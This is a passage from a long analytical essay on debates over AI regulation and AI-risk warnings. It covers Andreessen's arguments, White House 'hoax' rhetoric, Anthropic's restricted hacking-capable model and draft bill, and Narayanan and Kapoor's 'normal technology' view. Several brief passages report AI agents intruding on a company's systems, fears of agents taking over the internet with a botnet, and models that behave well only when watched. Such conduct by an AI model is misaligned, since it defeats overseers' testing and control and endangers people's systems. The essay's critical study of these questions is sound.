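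1. AI can prevent many deaths, for instance from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.
2. Slowing AI delays these benefits.
3. So people will die who would otherwise have lived.
4. Whoever caused the delay is responsible for something like murder.

The first step of Andreessen's argument looks stronger now than it did in 2023. He described AI as "a universal problem solver", and few people then expected it to solve a Millennium Prize problem within three years. A system that can do original research in mathematics may also be able to help with medicine, even though a proof about fluid flow doesn't itself save lives.

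The second step depends on what is being slowed. A rule that made developers check a new general-purpose model for hacking ability might delay that model by a few weeks without affecting software that reads X-rays, so "any deceleration" is too strong. Andreessen's more recent remarks also suggest that the release date of the next model matters less than he implied. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarises his view that change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect, because the world is messy and has eight billion people in it. In *Beyond P(doom)*, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026) say that many of the biggest barriers to progress come from regulation, policy choices and infrastructure. If that is right, faster approval of medical AI in hospitals would probably save more lives than a slightly earlier release of a more powerful chatbot.

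The last step, calling delay murder, is a moral judgement that applies in both directions. A company that released a system too early and so helped someone start an epidemic would also be responsible for deaths. Calling delay murder doesn't show which mistake would kill more people, and Andreessen didn't give the numbers needed to compare them.

He also attacked the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious danger before it is fully proven. He wrote that it would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire, and that its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power. The first claim is a fair criticism of the strictest version, which forbids anything not proved safe. But California's SB 53 is far milder. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The second claim is doubtful, because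 legal scholars usually trace the principle to West German air pollution policy in the 1970s.

### The claims inside the framings

The other parts of the two texts persuade more by description than by argument, but each description contains a claim that evidence could support or undermine.

| Framing | Factual claim inside it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Caution kills people | Safety rules delay life-saving uses of AI | How long a particular rule delays a particular use, and how many people die meanwhile |
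| The critics are a cult | People believe in the danger because of group pressure, not evidence | Whether outsiders reach similar views, and whether believers revise forecasts that fail |
| Baptists and bootleggers | Rules that sincere reformers want end up protecting big companies | Market shares and numbers of new firms before and after a rule, compared with places that lack it |
| Progress is a single quantity | Slowing one kind of AI slows all the benefits | Whether useful applications keep improving under rules aimed at dangerous ones |
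| AI is inevitable | No tolerable rule could change what people build, or when | The effect of past controls on technologies and their ingredients |
| Regulation is surrender to China | Rules would cost the United States its lead, and speed preserves the lead | How much rules slow American companies, and how quickly Chinese ones copy them |

Andreessen called the movement around AI risk a millenarian cult, meaning a group that expects a sudden transformation of the world and a reward for believers. Some of its members do live in close-knit communities in the San Francisco Bay Area. But most AI experts in Field's survey thought catastrophic risks deserved concern. Most also knew nothing about instrumental convergence beyond the name, so many of them are unlikely to have picked up their concern from the movement's core texts. Unlike a typical doomsday cult, the *AI 2027* team also graded its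 own predictions in public and reported that progress was slower than its scenario.

He also warned that cults can turn violent, and he had a point. The newsletter post *On AI Doom* describes an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in which a Molotov cocktail reached only the driveway gate. The man accused of the attack had written that AI companies were driving humanity towards near-certain extinction. People who write about extinction have good reason to condemn violence clearly, but violence by someone who holds a belief doesn't show that the belief is false.

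An economist coined the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to describe an alliance during Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from selling it illegally. In the June essay, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are companies that want rules to keep out competitors. Regulatory capture of this kind does happen. But Andreessen's main example, that the largest American banks grew after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, doesn't show that the reforms made them grow. And a law that applies mainly to the largest AI developers, as SB 53 does, is poorly suited to protecting them from small rivals.

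Andreessen added that anyone with a salary or grant for spreading panic about AI is "probably a Bootlegger". Guzman (2023) points out in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* that AI is central to many of the start-ups Andreessen invests in, so by that standard his own motives are suspect too. But Point Nine also invests in software companies, and its reply took the opposite side, so an investor's financial interest doesn't determine their opinion. To his credit, Andreessen said that questioning motives was not enough and that the arguments should be considered on their merits.

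In the manifesto, Andreessen treated progress as a single thing that people can only speed up or slow down. "We believe growth is progress," he wrote, and he listed "risk management" and "tech ethics" with "de-growth" as hostile ideas. He cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its value, which leaves society $49 for every dollar they earn. That estimate covers past innovations that succeeded in the market, so it is little help in predicting the harm a particular new one might do. In his June essay, however, Andreessen treated progress as something people can steer, since he wanted more effort to go into defensive AI and into cryptographic signatures that show whether a video is real.

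Andreessen argued that AI is inevitable by contrasting it with plutonium. Plutonium is rare, he wrote, while AI is "math and code" that anybody can learn from free courses, so stopping it would take a totalitarian world government. He was right about small models, which run on ordinary computers. But the largest models need huge data centres full of specialised chips that very few companies can make, and the United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022 without becoming totalitarian. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, notes that Chinese models still match or beat Western ones on some reasoning tasks. This suggests that export controls delay a competitor more than they stop it, though even a delay can be useful if someone uses the time to build a safeguard.

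The claim that AI is inevitable also conflicts with the claim that slowing it is a form of murder. If nobody can slow AI, nobody can kill people by slowing it. Andreessen could reply that one country's rules would slow AI only in that country, but his argument would then depend mainly on the race with China.

Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all and proposed that the West develop and adopt AI as fast as possible. Nine months later he undermined that plan in a post, quoted in Fortune (2024), that described security at American AI laboratories as "swiss cheese" and assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all their research and code. He offered no proof, and he was accepting a comparison with the Manhattan Project only for the sake of discussion. But if China could copy every advance overnight, faster American research would speed up both countries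 and barely change the gap between them. Better security would then protect the lead more than extra speed would. If China can't copy so easily, the lead is more secure, and a few weeks of testing are less likely to lose it.

### From the essays to the White House

Similar ideas soon appeared in American policy. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also made a version of the bootlegger argument, saying that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Vance did say that he was not dismissing every safety concern.

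The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, recommends removing regulations and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. The plan presents AI as a race, but it also recommends safety work: research into how AI systems work inside and how to control them, government tests of leading models for security risks, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. Bove reports that an executive order in December further weakened the states' safeguards and stated that American companies need to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

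In January 2026 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said at Davos that the United States could lose the AI race through a "fit of pessimism", which he called a self-inflicted injury. He worried about the prospect of 1,200 different state AI laws and about Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt the construction of data centres. Far more state AI bills fail than pass, so 1,200 is closer to the number of proposals than to the number of laws. Differing state rules could still be expensive, especially for small companies, and a single federal law might cost them less.

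Sacks also cited a Stanford report in which 83% of people surveyed in China saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% in the United States. American companies still built many of the world's best models, so these figures don't show that pessimism makes a country fall behind in AI. Optimism could still affect how quickly people adopt AI at work, and researchers could test this by comparing attitudes with later adoption across many countries. Pessimism also isn't confined to one party. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, called for limits on data centres a month before Sacks spoke.

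The people who made these arguments had something to gain. Sacks was a longtime technology investor, and Vance had worked in venture capital before entering politics. Officials could also expect economic growth and military power from a strong AI industry. Mark Zuckerberg published a manifesto in 2026, and Platformer observes that its proposals, such as faster approval of data centres, match the commercial interests of his company, Meta. Zuckerberg wrote that he could not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. Andreessen had made a similar remark in 2023, when he told readers to watch what worried AI builders did and ignore what they said. A builder could answer both men that a less careful rival might otherwise build advanced AI first, but every company can use that answer to justify carrying on. These interests don't make the claims false, but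 they are a good reason to check them carefully.

### Do these framings change opinions?

There is little experimental evidence on this question. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group of participants headlines about AI's benefits, which is close to the progress framing. But they asked what harms people expected from AI, not whether people supported safety rules.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested race messages more directly in a survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Everyone first read that experts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some participants read nothing more. Others read one of three short articles, which urged heavy American investment to stay ahead, warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or appealed to the common interests of humanity. All participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even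 if this made the race worse, and whether it should work with China to avoid the dangers, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

The articles did little to change people's answers. Even the comparison group had read about an arms race, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of the race framing itself, only of different messages about it. It also took place years before ChatGPT, when few people had firm opinions about AI, and it asked about military competition rather than rules for companies. A closer test would describe the same safety rule to one group as a precaution and to another as a delay in the race with China, and then compare support for it. Many of the participants in 2018 agreed with both more military investment and more cooperation, so they evidently saw less conflict between competing and being careful than the speeches in Paris and Davos suggested.

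## The argument that warnings are marketing or conspiracy, from GPT-2 to September 2026

Andreessen suspected that anyone paid to spread panic about AI was a "bootlegger", but he agreed that their arguments still needed an answer. Other critics treat the suspicion as the answer. Their reasoning, the argument from motive, has three steps:

1. People who warn about AI gain money, attention or protective rules if others believe them.
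2. People who gain from being believed will give a warning whether or not it is true.
3. So the warning is false.

Critics disagree about who gains from the warnings and how. Some say that warnings of doom are a form of advertising, because investors will pay for a product powerful enough to end the world. Others say that AI companies frighten governments into writing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. A third group points to charities and researchers whose grants depend on alarm. The first two accusations imply different behaviour. A company that only wanted publicity would warn loudly and fight any rule that cost it money, while one that wanted protection from rivals would lobby for rules.

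### What a motive can show

The first step is often true and the second sometimes is, but the third doesn't follow from them. If a reader puts the chance of some danger at 10% and then hears a warning about it, the warning should raise that estimate only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real. In the table, a and b are invented figures for how likely each speaker is to warn.

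estimate after the warning = 0.1a ÷ (0.1a + 0.9b)

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real (a) | Chance of warning if it is not (b) | Estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with nothing to gain | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Company that gains somewhat from alarm | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Company that would warn in any case | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Employee who gives up a job to warn | 30% | 5% | 40% |

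If a company would warn whether or not the risk was real, its warning tells the reader nothing, so the estimate stays at 10% rather than falling to zero. A motive can make someone's word worthless as evidence, but the reader still has whatever other evidence supported the 10%, such as tests of what models can do.

The same is true of tobacco. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, and rivals complained that the law would protect its market share. The rivals may have been right about the company's motive, but cigarettes still cause cancer.

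Motive matters most when outsiders can't check a claim. McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked several accounts that had used its models in ways that could support developing biological weapons. Outsiders can't read those conversations, so they have to rely on a company that benefits from looking vigilant. They can reasonably give such a claim less weight than a test that other people can repeat.

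### Two models that companies held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several fluent paragraphs. The company withheld the full version, saying people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

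The feared misuse hardly appeared after the full release either, so the delay can't be what prevented it. The sceptics were right about this model, but it is harder to say whether they were right about OpenAI's motives, because an honest mistake and a publicity stunt would have looked much the same from outside. The company got a great deal of press coverage, but it had also called the staged release an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong.

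Dario Amodei, who helped create GPT-2, later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The restriction clearly resembled the one on GPT-2 and drew similar suspicion.

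This time the warning held up better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, or turn them into working break-ins, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It found it unclear how much Mythos helped in practice with discovering them. Attackers can do a lot of damage without discovering new flaws, because many organisations are slow to install fixes for those already public. But Project Glasswing was meant to help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers reached them, so the uncertain gain in discovery was important to the programme.

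An ability expected around November arrived in April, seven months ahead of trend. Anyone who had planned a defence around the old trend lost seven months of preparation time, and by autumn cyberattacks by people using AI agents had risen sharply. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Restricting Mythos Preview was probably good publicity as well, but a claim that works as advertising can still be true.

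### A biology trial that favoured the sceptics

Companies had also warned that their models might help beginners make biological weapons. Hong and colleagues tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

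This is better evidence than a written quiz because much of the difficulty in biology is in the hands-on work. It supports the view that physical skill was still a serious obstacle in 2025, when several developers added safeguards against this danger. But the developers had said only that they couldn't rule out meaningful help, and when people guard against a danger they can't rule out, it will sometimes turn out not to exist.

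The trial doesn't show that the effect was zero. If half the novices complete a task and the two groups are equal in size, a trial with 153 people measures the difference to within about 16 percentage points either way. It also can't show how much later models help novices, or how much any model helps people with laboratory training.

AI companies had much the same motives for warning about GPT-2, Mythos Preview and biology, since each time they stood to gain from seeming powerful and responsible. But one warning was wrong, one was partly right, and one concerned a danger that a good experiment couldn't detect in the models of the time. A critic who looked only at motive would have judged all three the same way.

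### From a "Doomer Industrial Complex" to a "hoax"

In November 2025 David Sacks wrote that public distrust of AI was the product of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) explains in Fortune's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict AI rules or a halt to development. Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has come to focus partly on preventing catastrophes. The largest donor by far was Open Philanthropy, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's organisation. It replied that AI had enormous potential and posed unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on them.

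Sacks still had to show that this money caused the distrust. He cited the same gap between Chinese and American opinion of AI that he later raised at Davos, but the two countries differ in many other ways, so the gap is weak evidence that the donors caused it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which the billionaires don't talk about. This is a good objection because a campaign about extinction should mostly have produced fear of extinction. In the same month, Trippenbach and colleagues reported that such campaigns had failed to mobilise the public for long.

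The next warnings came from inside the companies. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had intruded on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said both cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

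*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 100 million people viewed Coxon's post within days. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million views. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election season and competition from open-source AI.

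Lichtenberg gives an explanation that doesn't need a conspiracy. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, and 77% of people in one survey worried about higher electricity prices, so many were ready to hear bad news about AI. He also describes an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience doesn't make him more credible than Leike or suggest fraud.

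Amodei (2026) published his own call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that the Hugging Face intrusion showed what a group of misaligned agents might try. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

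He proposed three steps. Every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with rivals such as China. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both supported the idea of pacing.

President Trump answered on Monday in six posts. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", compared it to the Russia investigation and climate change, and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) adds that he called opponents of the technology traitors. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. Vice President Vance was milder, telling reporters that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit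 of a Trojan horse". *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) notes that he also said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently.

The two men gave nearly opposite accounts of the companies' interests. If the rules would bankrupt the companies, their chiefs had no selfish reason to ask for them, but if the request was a Trojan horse, the rules would benefit the companies. Trump did say the rules would be ruinous "if strongly implemented", so both accounts could be true if the companies expected weak enforcement. That would be a good reason to write strong rules, and it wouldn't make the danger a hoax.

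"Hoax" also implies that the people giving the warning know it is false, and there is little sign that they do. Hinton left Google to speak freely, several safety researchers have given up jobs, and colleagues who stayed at Anthropic called Coxon's account accurate. Sincere people can still be badly mistaken, and a belief may spread through a company because everyone there hears it every day. That would be error rather than deception, and finding it requires examining the arguments.

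The administration acted as though some of the dangers were real. Later in September, it agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said the two had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The US treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. Trump may have been thinking only of military uses, so the agreement doesn't prove that he had changed his mind about AI takeover. But it conflicts with his claim in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

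### Philip Ball and the story the industry tells

The charge comes from more than one party. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), Ball argued that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He wrote that companies had cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else could understand, and that journalists had let them set the terms of the debate. He found it odd that a 27-year-old researcher's resignation could cause such a panic, and dismaying that so few reporters had asked where the claims came from. The linguist Emily Bender made a similar complaint in May. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her describing the warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power".

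Ball thinks the companies have been so successful that they now seem to believe the myth themselves, and he doesn't accuse anyone of a hoax. His explanation fits the evidence better than a conspiracy does, and it points to a real bias. People who expect AI to become immensely powerful are more likely to work at an AI company, so its employees agree partly because of who applied. A reporter who treats building AI as proof of expertise on its social effects will also leave out people who study those effects.

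But the industry can't have invented the story. Ball mentions Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. The companies did give the idea money and publicity. Ball also says that the real reply to the warnings concerns their framing rather than the numbers. This is the weakest part of the argument, because although a better framing would help people ask who is responsible for an accident, it wouldn't help them find out whether a model can break into a hospital's computers.

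Amodei has also complained about how others present the danger. In January 2026, he urged readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and blamed sensational social media accounts for some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 (Amodei, 2026). A cynic could say he was only protecting a more respectable kind of alarm, but if a theory treats both his warnings and his calls for sobriety as marketing, nothing he says could be evidence against it.

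### Who backed binding rules, and with what money

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than speeches. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. It had already endorsed SB 53. If its warnings were only advertising, it would be expected to oppose binding rules, as many investors and technology companies did. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers that included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

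So the advertising theory doesn't fit Anthropic very well. It may fit OpenAI better, since its chief executive called for pacing while its president, Greg Brockman, funded opponents of strict rules, though his donations were personal. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic a security risk and that the government temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. AI-related stocks also slipped after the calls for slower development, which is not the effect advertising is meant to have. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, also had a financial interest when he described the risks as overblown.

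Regulatory capture is harder to rule out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei means what he says and still argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead in the race when he asked everyone to slow down, and he wanted government to require tests that Anthropic already ran. Amodei's essay supports part of this reading, because he promises that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

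Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. He argues that bank supervisors have power because the law requires them, whereas Anthropic could withdraw access it had given voluntarily. He notes that the company advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. In his view, an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one, or at least hesitate to offend a possible employer. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

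Karpf uses the argument from motive well. He infers that Anthropic shouldn't design the remedy, not that the danger is false, and he explains how the company's interests could spoil the remedy. Amodei did ask governments to require evaluators at other companies, so he wasn't relying on goodwill alone, but that doesn't answer Karpf's question about who pays them.

The suspicion gained more support in October, when Politico obtained a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had privately shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the thresholds that SB 53 sets for a catastrophe. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.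 Companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state AI laws.

The word "imminent" matters because people may have to start building a defence long before the danger looks imminent. Anthropic agreed to revise its draft bill after safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft had translated existing proposals into legal language and left out newer ideas, including Amodei's on pacing. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replied that the draft was a very bad sign even as a starting point for negotiation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged the draft stronger than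 a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would override so much state law.

Anthropic's record on state law is also mixed. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that the company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 before endorsing the far weaker SB 53. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further than the leaked draft by calling for legislation with mandatory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A company that believed its warnings and also wanted to win could have done all of this, so Anthropic's conduct doesn't show how much it is motivated by fear and how much by ambition.

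### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The nonprofit had also organised the 2023 one-sentence warning about extinction, which Amodei signed. The new statement says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to court investors and staff, and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

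The organisers made three more specific charges, which Constantin (2026) lists in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. They said that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning about it in public, that it weakened its safety policy in February by dropping its commitments to pause on its own if necessary, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Readers can check the first charge against the company's filings for investors and the second against its published policy, without guessing at Amodei's state of mind.

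The signatories have interests too. One co-founded xAI, a competitor, and another heads a company that builds AI hardware. The organisers also timed the statement to attract the most attention. Their charges could still be true despite this, just as Anthropic's warnings could be true despite its wealth. The share sale still raised more than $81 billion, a record, and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The amount raised was about 80 times the total donations that Weiss-Blatt had counted.

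Many of the signatories distrust Anthropic because they believe advanced AI is dangerous. Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, and Nate Soares expects it to kill everyone. Max Tegmark has campaigned for a pause since 2023. They accuse Anthropic of helping to create the threat it describes, not of inventing one to attract customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company is losing allies who helped make it.

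Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus, who doubt that AI will wipe out humanity, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They could sign alongside Yampolskiy because the statement doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

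## "AI as Normal Technology", a developed case against alarm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, to transform the economy over decades, and to remain a tool that people control. The essay appeared two weeks after *AI 2027*, and readers soon treated the two as rivals.

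A technology that is "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense can still be harmful and unpredictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they pointed out that cars and social media had effects nobody foresaw, and they expect the same of AI. They also told readers not to adopt their view out of disappointment with GPT-5. A month earlier, after GPT-5's release, David Sacks had cited the state of the models to argue that the warnings were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think change will be slow even if AI's abilities keep growing fast, so their case doesn't depend on whether a new model is weak or strong. The progress that weakened Ng's argument therefore weakens theirs much less.

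### From methods to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as language models, from applications, which are products built with those methods. Adoption comes later, when people and organisations start to use the products. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides adoption into early use by individuals and the slower adaptation of society.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
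|---|---|---|
| Methods | A large language model | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and hardware is costly |
| Applications | A code editor built on the model | Mistakes are expensive in real use, and much practical knowledge exists only in people's heads |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with the editor | People need time to learn and to change their habits |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software becomes common | Firms, laws and professional rules have to change |

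The argument depends least on the limits on methods, since it is meant to hold no matter how much research speeds up. The limits on applications come from the outside world. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because every round of practice put people at risk.

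Test scores can hide this difficulty. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but much of a lawyer's most valuable work, such as preparing a filing, has no single correct answer to mark it against. A tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly repeating what the doctor already knew.

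Adoption can take the longest. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap between trying AI and relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The effect on the economy depends on the second number:

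gain in productivity = share of work hours that involve AI × gain in each of those hours

The study behind these figures estimated a productivity gain of 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI made each hour of use about 25% more productive. At that rate, workers would have to use AI in a fifth of their working hours to raise productivity by 5%.

### Power, control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case for safety by distinguishing intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Like Grace, they trace human power mainly to accumulated knowledge, and they stress the tools that come with it. AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who use it, rather than people with no help.

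"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that few real tasks will resemble chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing to the machine. It predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second prediction is hard to test. The paper discounts experiments in which an AI persuades people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate anyway. An AI that beat professional fundraisers would therefore not clearly refute the prediction.

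If greater ability can give an AI power, and power can lead to loss of control, people can intervene at either step. Those who expect superintelligence mostly try to ensure that a powerful system has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining that much power. They list many ordinary controls, such as audits, live monitoring, access to only the data a task requires, automatic shut-offs, and actions that people can reverse. With these, they hope to avoid both relying on the AI's own judgement and having a human approve every action, since the human would soon approve actions without checking them. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it did it.

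Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test AI on minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the possibility that a model might deceive its testers as an engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect its internals. But if a model can recognise a test and behaves well only while people are watching, its record in minor jobs is a less reliable guide to its behaviour in major ones.

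"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. A request for a persuasive email gives a model no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so email filters, safer browsers and staff training offer better protection than a refusal. The paper favours screening purchases of dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons.

All this is part of a policy they call resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that society can absorb a shock and limit the damage. They contrast it with non-proliferation, which limits who can build or obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on openly released models. They think such limits would need ever harsher enforcement as training gets cheaper, and would leave many products dependent on a few models. One flaw could then expose all those products, much as flaws in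 Microsoft Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s.

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Accident reports, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems | Helps | Helps |
| Open models, more competition, several regulators | Helps defenders and spreads power | Could make a dangerous system harder to control |
| Licences and limits on who may build | Concentrates power and creates single points of failure | Could help people contain it |

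Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict. They recommend adopting the policies in the first row whatever happens, and those in the second row cautiously, while staying ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor say the risk of biological weapons is real and want the government to fund research on AI's dangers, so their essay isn't an argument for doing little or nothing. They think that if AI is a normal technology, the larger problems will be inequality, surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the decline of the free press. They reject policies that make sense only if superintelligence is coming, arguing that estimates of that danger differ by orders of magnitude because nobody has similar past events to count or a precise model to calculate from. They add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

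That last principle is attractive but hard to apply. Reasonable people also reject the belief that openly released models are safe, and the people harmed by a bad release have no say in it.

### Bold users and fast laboratories

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project team that wrote *AI 2027*, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may be slow to buy prediction software, but 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions.

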